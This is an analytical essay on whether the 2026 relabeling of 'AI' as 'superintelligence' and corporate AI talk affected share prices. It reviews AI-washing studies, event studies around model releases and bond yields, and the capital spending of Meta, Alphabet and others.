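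Accounts differ on whether Microsoft replaced "AI" with "SI" in its earnings release. Moon reports that the company kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times in Nadella's letter to shareholders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeats a claim from a Yahoo Finance post that all three companies made the switch in their earnings releases. Yahoo Finance may have counted the shareholder letter as part of the results. Moon's account is more specific, so the table below follows it.

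| Company | Signed the accord | Wording after the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Yes, through xAI | Promised the name SpaceXSI; used SI in its quarterly report | Lange; Moon |
| Tesla | No | Both terms on its earnings call | Moon |
| Meta | Yes | SI on its earnings call | Moon |
| Nvidia | Yes | Huang called data centers "super intelligence factories" | Lange |
| Microsoft | No | AI in its results; SI in its shareholder letter | Moon |
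| Salesforce | No | Announced that AIForce would become SIForce | InternetUA |
| IBM | No | SI in its earnings release | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Alphabet | Yes, through Google | AI in its results | Moon |
| Amazon | No | AI in its results | Moon |
| OpenAI | Yes | Its chief executive still said "AI" in public in early October | Lange |
| Anthropic | Yes | No SI label on its models in early October | Lange |

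Whether a company signed the accord was a poor predictor of whether it adopted the new term. Google's chief executive signed, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept the old term when reporting to investors. Salesforce and IBM had not signed but adopted the new term. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations depend most on expectations of future capability, showed little interest in relabeling their products.

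### Political favor

The timing strongly suggests a political motive. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce could have adopted "superintelligence" in their results or product names at any time since Meta did so in 2025, but they waited until the president asked for it. Salesforce moved within hours of a threat. Several executives were still getting used to the word. At the White House on September 29, Musk said "A.I." and then corrected himself to "S.I., pardon me". Huang made the same slip and promised, "I am going to get good at this", as Lawler reported in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026).

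Some representatives of AI companies told Lawler anonymously that their companies planned to use "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. One compared it to "Gulf of America", Trump's replacement for "Gulf of Mexico", which many but not all oil executives adopted. California, by contrast, ordered its state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

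Siegler argues in *SIgh* (2026) that using the term "Super Intelligence" had become a loyalty test, and that executives had little choice but to pass it because refusing could hurt their companies' business and therefore their shareholders. "Little choice" is an overstatement, since Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI" in their results. But Siegler is right that pleasing the president can be worth money to a company, which might win contracts or avoid an investigation. Investors who expected this would pay more for its shares, so the share price could rise after a company adopted "SI" even if no investor had changed their mind about its technology. Researchers would have to rule out this explanation as well as real capability, revenue and the label's effect on beliefs.

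### A hostile public

Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley also worried that public anger about AI and data centers would slow the industry. Communities were forming bipartisan coalitions against data centers, and younger workers feared for their careers. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used in data centers, called them "super intelligence factories" to make them sound better.

The new name was a poor choice if the aim was to win over the public. Lawler reports that in a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Support for the new name may grow as people get used to it. YouGov asked only which term was better, and the name could still influence people who dislike it.

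The bigger problem is that the name "Super Intelligence" seems unlikely to reassure people who worry about AI. Most Americans who worry about AI do so because they think it is real and powerful, and the new name implies that it is even more powerful than they thought. Few people shared Trump's complaint that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites a poll in which 68% backed a bill to slow AI down.

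### Investors, including the president

24/7 Wall St. interprets the new wording as an attempt to justify the next round of capital spending to investors. This is possible, and Microsoft did use "SI" in a letter to shareholders. But Alphabet and Amazon kept saying "AI", although they also had huge spending plans to defend. Musk's remark about Tesla's robot fits the theory even less well, because he used "SI" to describe something the robot did not yet have, which would be an unlikely way to try to raise the share price.

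Trump had a financial interest of his own. His accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares on August 21, a month before the UN speech, and the purchase became public on the day of the "enemy" post, according to Novaknown. Of the largest listed companies, Meta had tied its AI brand most closely to "superintelligence", so it stood to gain if the government made the word respectable. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't explain the campaign well. If the renaming had raised Meta's share price by 1%, Trump would have made between $50,000 and $250,000, which is small compared with the usual daily changes in the shares' value.

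### SpaceX's 19.57% rise

Lange reported on October 6 that SpaceX shares had risen 19.57% in a week, to $173.94. Lange puts the company's market value at about $1.34 trillion, so the rise added roughly $219 billion. The AI division's revenue in the second quarter was $2.56 billion. If the new name had caused the whole rise, it would have added market value equal to about 21 years of the division's revenue at that rate.

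Musk's posts cannot explain any rise on at least three of the five trading days in Lange's week, because those days came before he wrote them. He posted on a Sunday, when the stock market was closed. Lange does not break the rise down by day, or subtract the movement of the wider market as an event study would.

Plenty else happened in or around those days that could have moved the shares:

- On September 29 Trump signed the order, and Musk signed the accord and appeared with him at the White House. SpaceX sells rocket launches to the government, so investors may have welcomed signs of good relations.
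- On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which suggested that the administration would give the industry more attention.
- Nvidia disclosed that SpaceXAI would use its new Vera processors, although Lange does not date this.

Investors were also still reacting to the division's second-quarter revenue, which had risen 247% from a year earlier. Lange is right that a new name "moves zero dollars of cash flow", but it may still have moved the share price, which also depends on what investors expect.

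A better test would compare SpaceX's closing price on Friday, October 2, with its opening price on Monday, October 5. Musk's posts came between the two, and this short window includes much less unrelated news. Subtracting the weekend change in other AI companies' shares would remove most of the effect of the Super Intelligence Force, which concerned the whole industry.

### Comparing companies that switched with those that did not

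Researchers could apply the same idea to the other companies by calculating the abnormal return of each one that switched around the date it first used "SI", averaging the results, and subtracting the average for companies that kept "AI" over the same days. Neither Lange nor Moon makes this comparison, and there are so few companies that a modest effect would be hard to find.

Take SpaceX, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM as the companies that switched, and Alphabet and Amazon as the ones that did not. Suppose each company's shares typically move 3% a day for reasons of their own. Over three days that comes to 3% × √3, or about 5.2%. The *standard error*, which measures how far chance alone would usually push the difference between the two averages, is then

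5.2% × √(1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 4.3%

By the usual statistical standard, the difference would have to be about twice that, or 8.5%, to be confidently distinguished from chance. The true threshold would be higher, because shares move more than usual when companies report their results. Hui and Tan found a smaller effect, 6.6%, for Chinese companies that took fashionable names.

A second difficulty is that Meta told investors about personalized SI on the same call as it reported its profits, and profits that beat forecasts can easily move a share price by several percent. Researchers would have to adjust for how far each company's results differed from what analysts expected. Salesforce's announcement avoids this problem because it came without results, but it came only hours after the president had threatened anyone who used the old term.

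Even a clear difference would not explain why investors had paid more. One way to find out is to compare companies by how much they sell to the federal government. If "SI" raises share prices because it wins political favor, companies that sell a lot to the government should gain more from using the term than companies that don't. If it raises prices because investors expect more capable systems, government sales should matter little.

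## Whether investors reward talk about AI or work on it

Too few companies switched to "SI" to show reliably how a label affects a company's valuation, but thousands of companies discuss AI in annual reports and on earnings calls. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of that talk described real work, and some was *AI washing*, which means overstating how much AI a company has, uses or invests in. Researchers try to tell them apart by measuring talk and work separately and comparing the two.

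### Comparing words with staff

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025), by Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, measures talk about AI and work on it at 721 US companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. To measure talk, Li took executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, used ChatGPT to filter out passages that did not describe current, in-house AI work, and counted the terms most closely associated with "AI" in each year. To measure work, Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of jobs at each company whose descriptions contained an AI term, which averaged 0.4%.

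Talk and work go together when one compares different companies. Those that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff later. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, likewise found that what companies write about AI in annual reports is closely related to their AI job postings. But large, rich companies do more of both. When Li compared each company only with itself at other times, an increase in talk did not predict an increase in AI staff over the next two years. It had done so before 2019. Talk therefore helps investors identify which companies work on AI, but in recent years it has not told them when a company is about to do more. (Résumés would miss some kinds of follow-through, such as buying chips.)

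Investors rewarded talk about AI slightly. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies' scores vary) in a company's score for AI talk was associated with an extra abnormal return of 0.25% over the three days around an earnings announcement. AI staff made no detectable difference to returns over those three days.

The pattern changed over the following year. Li measured the *buy-and-hold abnormal return*, which is how much more a shareholder earns than the market by keeping the shares. After 360 days, an extra standard deviation of talk about AI went with a gain of 1.4% at companies that had some AI staff during the year after the talk, and a loss of 1.2% at companies that had none. At 180 days, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

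AI staff was associated with much larger gains, but the estimate is unstable. In the 2025 paper, one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with a 25% higher return over 360 days. On a later poster for *AI Washing*, after changes to both measures, Li puts the gain at 9.3% over 12 months. A standard deviation is about 1.2% of the workforce, or three times the average share of AI staff, so it is a big change for most of these companies.

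Li's poster reports that executives talked far more about AI on earnings calls within a week of a planned sale of new shares, although the number of AI staff did not rise. Investors also rewarded this talk roughly seven times as much as at other times, which would make the gain well over 1% per standard deviation. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an IPO. The result suggests that executives were being opportunistic, but investors may also have taken AI plans more seriously when the company was about to have the money to carry them out.

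Li also compared chief executives whose wealth depended heavily on the share price with those whose wealth depended little on it. After ChatGPT came out, companies run by the first group increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the others, with little or no difference in AI staff.

### The Chinese study

In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) applied the same approach to about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using 45,128 quarterly observations from early 2018 to mid-2025. They too excluded information technology companies, along with financial ones.

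Their measure of talk covers pictures as well as words. They searched company reports and investor presentations for 142 AI terms and calculated how prominent the terms were. They then had Qwen-VL, an AI model that can read images, compare the charts with the text beside them and score the exaggeration from 0 to 1. A chart with specific accuracy figures that match the text scores close to 0, and a generic picture beside grand claims scores close to 1. On 500 documents the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. The final score is

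rhetoric = frequency of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration)

Wen and Guo call this the "AI Washing Risk Score", but it mostly measures how much a company talks about AI. A company with a frequency of 3 and no exaggeration scores 3, the same as one with a frequency of 2 and an exaggeration of 0.5.

Wen and Guo measured work on AI with an index that combines three measures: the share of new patents that are invention patents, which examiners scrutinize more closely than other kinds; the software and data assets added to the balance sheet, relative to revenue; and the share of total pay that goes to technical research staff. The pay measure includes researchers who don't work on AI. They flagged a company as washing in a given quarter if its rhetoric was in the top 30% for its industry and its work over the following four quarters was in the bottom half.

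An additional standard deviation of AI rhetoric was associated with an abnormal return of 1.26% over seven days. The table compares the result for flagged and other companies.

| Abnormal return per extra standard deviation of rhetoric | Seven days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Companies not flagged as washing | +1.2% | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Companies flagged as washing | +2.0% | −7.1% |

The difference between the two groups over seven days could easily be due to chance, so investors do not seem to have recognized washing at first. Some did later: long-term institutions held smaller stakes in the flagged companies as those companies' rhetoric increased, while institutions that trade frequently bought more shares in companies with more rhetoric. The flagged companies had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, as the catering theory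 predicts.

### Whether the talk caused the returns

If investors had overpaid by 2% because of empty talk and then corrected the mistake, the shares should have fallen by about 2%. They lost 7.1%, so something else probably went wrong at these companies.

The definition of washing makes this likely because it uses information from after the talk. Suppose a company praises AI in its spring report and loses its biggest customer in the summer. Its shares fall, it cuts research to save money, and Wen and Guo's rule then counts its spring talk as washing. The talk didn't cause the fall or the cut, and nobody could have known in the spring that it would be counted as washing. Li's results have a milder form of the same problem, since Li also identifies washing from what companies did over the following year.

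The seven-day gain may be a response to profits rather than to talk about AI, because companies discuss both when they report earnings. Wen and Guo did not adjust for whether profits beat analysts' forecasts, and they compared different companies within an industry. Li adjusted for earnings surprises and compared each company with itself, so the US estimate of 0.25% is more convincing than the Chinese estimate, which is about five times as large. Wen and Guo's results table measures the gain around earnings announcements, but their methods section says they used the day when the media or a regulator first identified a company as washing. Shares would be unlikely to rise on that news, so the table is probably right.

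Wen and Guo tried to isolate cause and effect in two ways. First, they predicted a company's rhetoric from that of companies in other industries in the same province, and used only the predicted part. This works if local fashions in talk affect a company's shares only through its own talk, but a provincial AI subsidy could affect both local talk and the company's shares. They applied this method only to the 180-day returns, not to the initial gain. Second, they treated ChatGPT's release as an outside shock. Companies with a history of talking a lot about AI and investing little in it talked even more afterward, and their investment fell relative to that of other companies. This is fairly good evidence that some managers exploit a fashion, but the test did not include share prices.

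Talk about AI therefore seems likely to have a small short-term effect, while the evidence that investors later punish empty talk is weaker. Neither study includes technology companies, so they provide little evidence about AI developers, although a 0.25% gain would add about $5.5 billion to Anthropic's early December value.

### How common AI washing is

Wen and Guo flagged 12.4% of their quarterly observations as washing. Much of that figure follows from their cut-offs. Their rule flags observations in the top 30% for talk about AI and the bottom half for work on it, so it would flag 15% if talk and work were unrelated. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the companies that talked most about AI were, if anything, a little less likely than others to do little work on it.

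Their companion paper, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), reports the same 12.4% for a larger set of 88,412 observations from 4,892 companies. A rule picked out candidates, and six experts reviewed a sample. But the number of candidates is hard to believe. The rule required talk about AI in the top quarter and investment in the bottom quarter, and it reportedly found 21,847 cases. A quarter of the observations is 22,103, so almost all the observations with the most talk would also have to be among those with the least investment, which contradicts their other study.

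China's securities regulator confirmed a violation involving AI disclosures in 1.4% of observations, a more solid figure but probably too low, because regulators don't catch everything. Li counted 246 cases in the United States between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years, roughly 1.6% of the observations from those years. Clear cases of AI washing therefore seem uncommon, though milder exaggeration could be much more common.

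### Announcements and filings

British investors barely reacted when large companies announced AI investments. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, examined 138 announcements by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from 2019 to 2023. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.114%, which was not statistically significant. Early adopters lost value, and larger companies did worse than smaller ones.

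The British result is compatible with Li's. If a large company's shares typically move 1.5% a day for company-specific reasons, the average of 138 such moves would vary by about 0.13% by chance, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.25%. The result does make an effect of several percent unlikely for companies of this size. Most of the announcements also came before the excitement over ChatGPT began or soon after.

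Marcin Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* (2025) found 59 filings from January to May 2023 in which US-listed companies reported important events and mentioned ChatGPT. According to a summary by Mirova, a fund manager, the company's stock had a significant abnormal return on the same day or the next in 23 of these cases. Chance would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. However, such filings often contain other news, including quarterly results, and a significant return can be a loss.

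Share prices may also influence what executives talk about. Another study summarized by Mirova found that companies that discussed generative AI more on earnings calls had larger abnormal returns over three days. Higher abnormal returns also predicted more such talk later, but this link disappeared after adjusting for characteristics such as how innovative a company was. If executives do talk more about AI because their share prices rose, a simple comparison of talk and returns would overstate how much the talk raises share prices.

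*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies by the gap between their AI talk and efforts, found that investors overvalued AI washing for the first three quarters after the disclosure. Similarly, Li could not detect a penalty until nine months had passed.

### Share prices when a new model comes out

When a developer releases a model, investors can test it as well as hear claims about it. Kodali and Gao (2024), in *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs*, measured the returns of 20 leading AI-related companies around three OpenAI releases. They found statistically significant returns of 3.94% for ChatGPT, 6.66% for GPT-4 and 4.55% for GPT-4o.

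These gains are much larger than the gains for talk, but the evidence is weak. Kodali and Gao chose companies that were leaders in AI by 2024, and companies tend to become leaders partly because their shares have done well. The 20 shares also tend to rise and fall together, so each release is closer to one independent observation than to twenty. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to move money.

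A larger study found little effect of AI releases on share prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) originally covered 15 releases, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 update extended this to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around randomly chosen dates. But Nvidia's price is so volatile that an increase of a few percent could go undetected over that period.

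### What bond yields add

Andrews and Farboodi were mainly interested in US government bonds, because the price of an AI company's shares also depends on its profits. A bond's *yield* is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until the government repays it. Yields depend partly on how much people want to save. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone. In standard theory, either belief pushes long-term yields up.

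Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds around the average release, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure was about 13%. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer.

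Taken literally, the simplest economic model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity less likely. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to 1.47 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Investors are very unlikely to have become that pessimistic while paying record prices for AI shares.

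Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic. AI might mainly enrich wealthy people, who save more of their income and so buy more bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If that were the reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it.

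*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) presents a bigger problem for the idea that yields respond to the pace of AI progress. It also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Across 47 releases, yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, for an overall effect close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive shifted similarly around both kinds, so yields should have moved the same way around both if they were responding to the pace of progress. The paper also found no meaningful difference in yield changes based on a model's performance or the direction of the forecast shift. Investors may care about who profits from AI, since developers keep more of the gains from closed models, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

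### What a response to a release says about hype

News moves a share price only to the extent that investors did not expect it. Suppose a developer will be worth $1.1 trillion if its next model is good and $900 billion if it is poor, and investors think there is an 80% chance that it will be good. Before the release, the company is worth $1.06 trillion. A good model would raise that value by only 3.8%, although the company is worth $200 billion more with a good model than with a poor one. A poor model would lower it by 15%.

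Event studies measure changes in a price, so they can't show whether its level reflects hype. If exaggerated claims had convinced investors that a good model was certain, the company would already be worth $1.1 trillion, and an excellent model would not raise the price. A small response therefore doesn't show that investors think little of AI, and the price may have contained hype even if the response is large.

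Releases also combine a new model with claims about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a step toward AGI, for example, investors could have responded to the model, the claim or both. Researchers could better separate the two by studying days when an outside body publishes a surprising test result and the developer announces nothing. Until 2026 researchers also had to use companies such as Nvidia as stand-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic's listing now lets them study a company whose main business is developing AI models.

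The table compares the main estimates.

| Study | Country | Effect | Time window | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | US | +0.25% per standard deviation of AI talk | 3 days | Excludes technology companies |
| Li | US | −1.2% per standard deviation of talk without AI staff | 360 days | Identifies washing from later behavior |
| Wen and Guo | China | +1.26% per standard deviation of AI rhetoric | 7 days | No adjustment for earnings surprises |
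| Wen and Guo | China | −7.1% per standard deviation of rhetoric at companies flagged as washing | 180 days | Identifies washing from later behavior |
| Kurter and Bhatti | UK | +0.114% after AI investment announcements (not significant) | 1 day | Too few announcements to detect a small effect |
| *A trillion dollars race* | US | Significant returns after 23 of 59 filings that mentioned ChatGPT | Same or next day | Other news in the same filings |
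| Kodali and Gao | Not specified | +3.9% to +6.7% for 20 AI-related shares | Around three releases | Companies chosen with hindsight |
| Andrews and Farboodi | US | Yields down by more than 0.1 points for some bonds | 30 trading days before and after | Several conflicting explanations |
| Björkegren | US | Yields down about 0.1 points for closed models and up about 0.1 for open ones | 15 trading days before and after | Overlapping releases and little data |

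## Superintelligence and capital spending

In July 2026, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to put a combined $724 billion or so into capital spending that year and nearly $950 billion in 2027 (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). *Capital spending* is money for lasting assets, here mostly chips, data centers and power equipment. A company that expects to build superintelligence has a reason to spend more than its present sales justify. The spending also makes its claim easier to believe than talk alone, which costs almost nothing, because a company that privately thought the goal impossible would be wasting its money.

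The table gives each company's expected spending for 2026. Alphabet's and Microsoft's figures come from Wittenstein and Vlastelica, Amazon's from a Fortune headline about chief executive Andy Jassy, and Meta's from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

| Company | Capital spending expected in 2026 | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | July 2026 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | July 2026 |
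| Microsoft | More than $190 billion (analysts' estimate) | July 2026 |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | October 2026 |

Microsoft's spending rose 70% to $41 billion in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026), and Meta's rose 80% to $34.9 billion in the third.

SpaceX spent $18.37 billion in the second quarter, including $15.83 billion on AI computing, about six times its AI division's revenue that quarter. BNN Bloomberg's *A strong profit report from SpaceX helps lift AI stocks* (2026) reports that a strong profit in the company's next results, in October, lifted other AI shares too. SpaceX's shares fell 9.1% on October 22 in a wider sell-off of technology shares.

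### How a distant goal can justify a data center

Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and will earn $15 billion a year for five years, after which its chips are obsolete. If investors require a return of 15% a year, those profits are worth about $50 billion today, so the company loses $50 billion. But if the data center also raises the company's chance of building a superintelligence worth $20 trillion by a quarter of a percentage point, that extra chance is worth $50 billion, and the project breaks even. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so a manager who believes in the goal can use it to justify a huge budget without skeptical shareholders being able to prove the estimate wrong.

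Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hardly need the prospect of superintelligence to justify their capital spending, because they rent much of their computing power to customers. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion in capital spending would leave the company short of capacity. Meta had no such business. As Roytburg (2026) explains in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, Meta has to earn the money back through its own products, mainly advertising. AI has made its ad system 15.7% better at turning views into sales, so Meta can justify its spending by advertising gains as well as by the pursuit of superintelligence.

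Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that other companies were offering to rent Meta's computing power for well over what Meta had paid. He confirmed plans for a cloud business but said it would be "foolish" to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit, because selling intelligence would earn a much higher margin. Holding back capacity is better evidence of what he believes than buying the chips was. It costs a company with weak models more than one with strong models, because the weak company would gain more by renting its chips out. This difference in cost is Michael Spence's condition for a credible signal. The rental offers also make the original purchase less convincing as evidence, because Meta could recover much of the money by renting out the chips if its models failed, at least while chips are scarce.

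### When spending stops being good evidence

Investors can infer less about a company's beliefs from its spending when somebody else would bear the loss. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and returns $50 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A developer that pays for it alone needs at least a 20% chance of success to break even on average, so its decision to go ahead suggests that it thinks the chance is at least that high.

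Now suppose the developer pays only $1 billion, and its chip supplier lends the other $9 billion in return for $12 billion if the project succeeds. The developer would keep $38 billion if the project succeeded and lose $1 billion if it failed, so it would break even at a 2.6% chance of success. An ordinary lender would refuse those terms unless it thought success was at least 75% likely. But if the chips cost the supplier only $3 billion to make and it had no other buyer for them, the supplier would break even at 17%. The two companies might therefore go ahead with a project that neither would have paid for alone.

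Meta has moved some way in this direction. It raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026 and bought back no shares, compared with $10.2 billion a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). It also held $90 billion in cash and securities, so lenders were taking little risk. Shareholders bear more of the risk, and Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* reports that Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares in October, partly to preserve that control and partly to help pay for AI.

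Spending is also weak evidence when each company spends because its rivals do. Willy Lee of the venture firm Neostellar Capital told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were holding hands with Alphabet and "jumping in to spend". A company that thinks superintelligence very unlikely may still match its rivals' budgets, because it could lose its existing business if it is wrong. Investors may then count four enormous budgets as four independent judgments when three of the companies were copying the first. A company could stay out, as Apple did by avoiding large AI budgets and using other developers' models. Apple's shares had gained 23% in 2026 by late July.

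By then, according to Jason Lemire, an investment manager at Bold Wealth Partners, investors who had once welcomed more capital spending wanted less of it. If executives had been spending mainly to please investors, as the catering theory suggests, they should have cut their budgets. Alphabet and Meta instead raised theirs, which suggests that they believe in what they are buying. However, Gerut (2026) reported that Meta raised its plan in April partly because components had become more expensive, and paying more for the same chips is not evidence of a company's confidence.

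### Meta's share price after six sets of results

Meta is the best case for comparing a label with spending, because it repeatedly promised "personal superintelligence" while its budget roughly doubled. Its shares rose 11.5% in after-hours trading on July 30, 2025, the day Zuckerberg published his letter on the subject, according to Fortune (2025). The letter probably contributed little to the rise, because Meta had just forecast revenue well above analysts' estimates. The Star's *Meta shares jump as AI fuels ad sales, outweighing big capital costs* (2025) attributes the jump to that forecast and to AI's help in selling advertisements.

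That October, Meta warned that its costs would grow much faster in 2026 because of infrastructure and pay for the AI experts it had hired, according to Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). The shares fell 11% the next day amid plans to borrow for AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Stocks Slide on Meta’s Big AI Spending Plans* (2025). Alphabet also raised its spending forecast that week, to as much as $93 billion, when analysts had expected about $81 billion. The Star's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025) reports that Alphabet's shares rose 6.2% in after-hours trading after total revenue beat expectations and both advertising and cloud computing grew steadily.

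In January 2026 Meta announced that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/29/2026* (2026) describes a "big gain" for Meta's shares on a day when Microsoft's fell 10%.

In April Meta added another $10 billion to both ends of its capital spending range. This time, according to Doolpa's *Meta Q1 2026* (2026), its shares fell 8.55%, the biggest drop in six months, although revenue had grown by a third. Expectations were already high, since the shares had risen around 24% in the previous month. City AM's *Big Tech results* reports that analysts at the broker Hargreaves Lansdown considered the fall an overreaction.

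On July 28, 2026, the day before Meta's next results, Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that AI might soon deliver "personal superintelligence to everyone". Meta then reported a profit of $6.18 a share, below the $7.19 analysts had expected. Its *free cash flow*, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, had fallen 91% to $784 million, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*. On July 30, Meta's shares fell 8% while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose 2.8%, as Choe (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008*. Meta's abnormal return was therefore about −11%. Microsoft gained 15.5% the same day after reporting strong cloud growth and no big increase in its planned spending.

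Some analysts thought investors were being too harsh. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* argues that without one-off charges, Meta's operating profit would have been close to 37% of revenue instead of 31%, and keeps its fair value estimate at $850 a share. The shares were trading around $561 after the results.

When Meta announced its October 2026 results, it cited "major milestones this quarter toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", including Muse Wonder, its first frontier model (Meta, 2026). The shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading but closed 7% down the next day, when the Nasdaq fell 2.6%. Meta's free cash flow had turned negative, and a few hours before the results a New Mexico judge had ordered the company to pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal. The reversal is also a reason to be careful with the 11.5% gain of July 2025, which is another after-hours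 figure.

| Results | What Meta announced | Capital spending | Share price afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Letter on personal superintelligence; strong revenue forecast | $17 billion in the quarter | +11.5% (after hours) |
| October 2025 | Much higher costs in 2026 | $72.2 billion in 2025 | −11% |
| January 2026 | First plan for 2026 | $115–135 billion planned for 2026 | Big gain |
| April 2026 | Higher plan; revenue up 33% | $125–145 billion planned | −8.55% |
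| July 2026 | Superintelligence op-ed; profit below forecasts | $130–145 billion planned | −8% |
| October 2026 | Superintelligence "milestones"; negative free cash flow | $135–145 billion planned | −7% |

The label cannot explain these share price moves, because Meta used it prominently before a large rise and before two large falls. The size of the spending plan explains them little better. The shares rose after the largest increase in planned spending, in January 2026, and fell after two minor changes to the low end of the planned range. Profits relative to forecasts match more of the moves. Meta's profits were much higher than expected in July 2025 and missed forecasts in July and October 2026.

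Alphabet's shares rose in April 2026 after it committed up to $185 billion in capital spending, then fell more than 7% in July when it raised the figure again and reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 IPO. Its investors seem to have accepted rising budgets while free cash flow was positive. Meta's investors were less tolerant, as its shares fell in October 2025 and April 2026 even though its free cash flow was still positive.

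The promise of superintelligence might still support Meta's share price, even if one-day moves don't show it. For example, shares that fell 8% might have fallen 10% without that promise. But if investors expected Meta to build superintelligence, its shares should be expensive relative to its current profits. In late July 2026 they traded at around 14 times the profits analysts expected, well below their ten-year average of 20. Any premium for the label was too small to outweigh investors' worries about the cost.

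### How a developer's growth becomes its suppliers' sales

Developers without their own data centers sign contracts for computing power years in advance, and investors in their suppliers treat those contracts as future sales. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's amended prospectus discloses commitments to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

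A cloud company's *backlog* is the value of the contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. *3 of 4 Mag 7 Tech Giants Slumped on CapEx Concerns* (24/7 Wall St., April 2026) reported that Google's backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Google equals more than a quarter of that sum, though the companies may have signed part of it later. If investors become more optimistic about Anthropic, they may therefore raise Alphabet's share price both for its cloud sales to Anthropic and for its stake in the company. Pessimism would have the opposite effect. An investor who owns Anthropic, Alphabet and Amazon to spread risk is therefore less diversified than it appears, because all three investments depend partly on the same forecast for Anthropic.

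The commitments, which Sean calls a firm floor under the cloud companies' backlogs, are only as reliable as Anthropic's ability to pay. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic cannot leave its suppliers, although its own customers can leave at any time. Because Anthropic would suffer badly if it signed such contracts and then failed to grow, signing them is a far more credible sign of confidence than using a word like "superintelligence". But if Anthropic stopped paying, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would share the loss.

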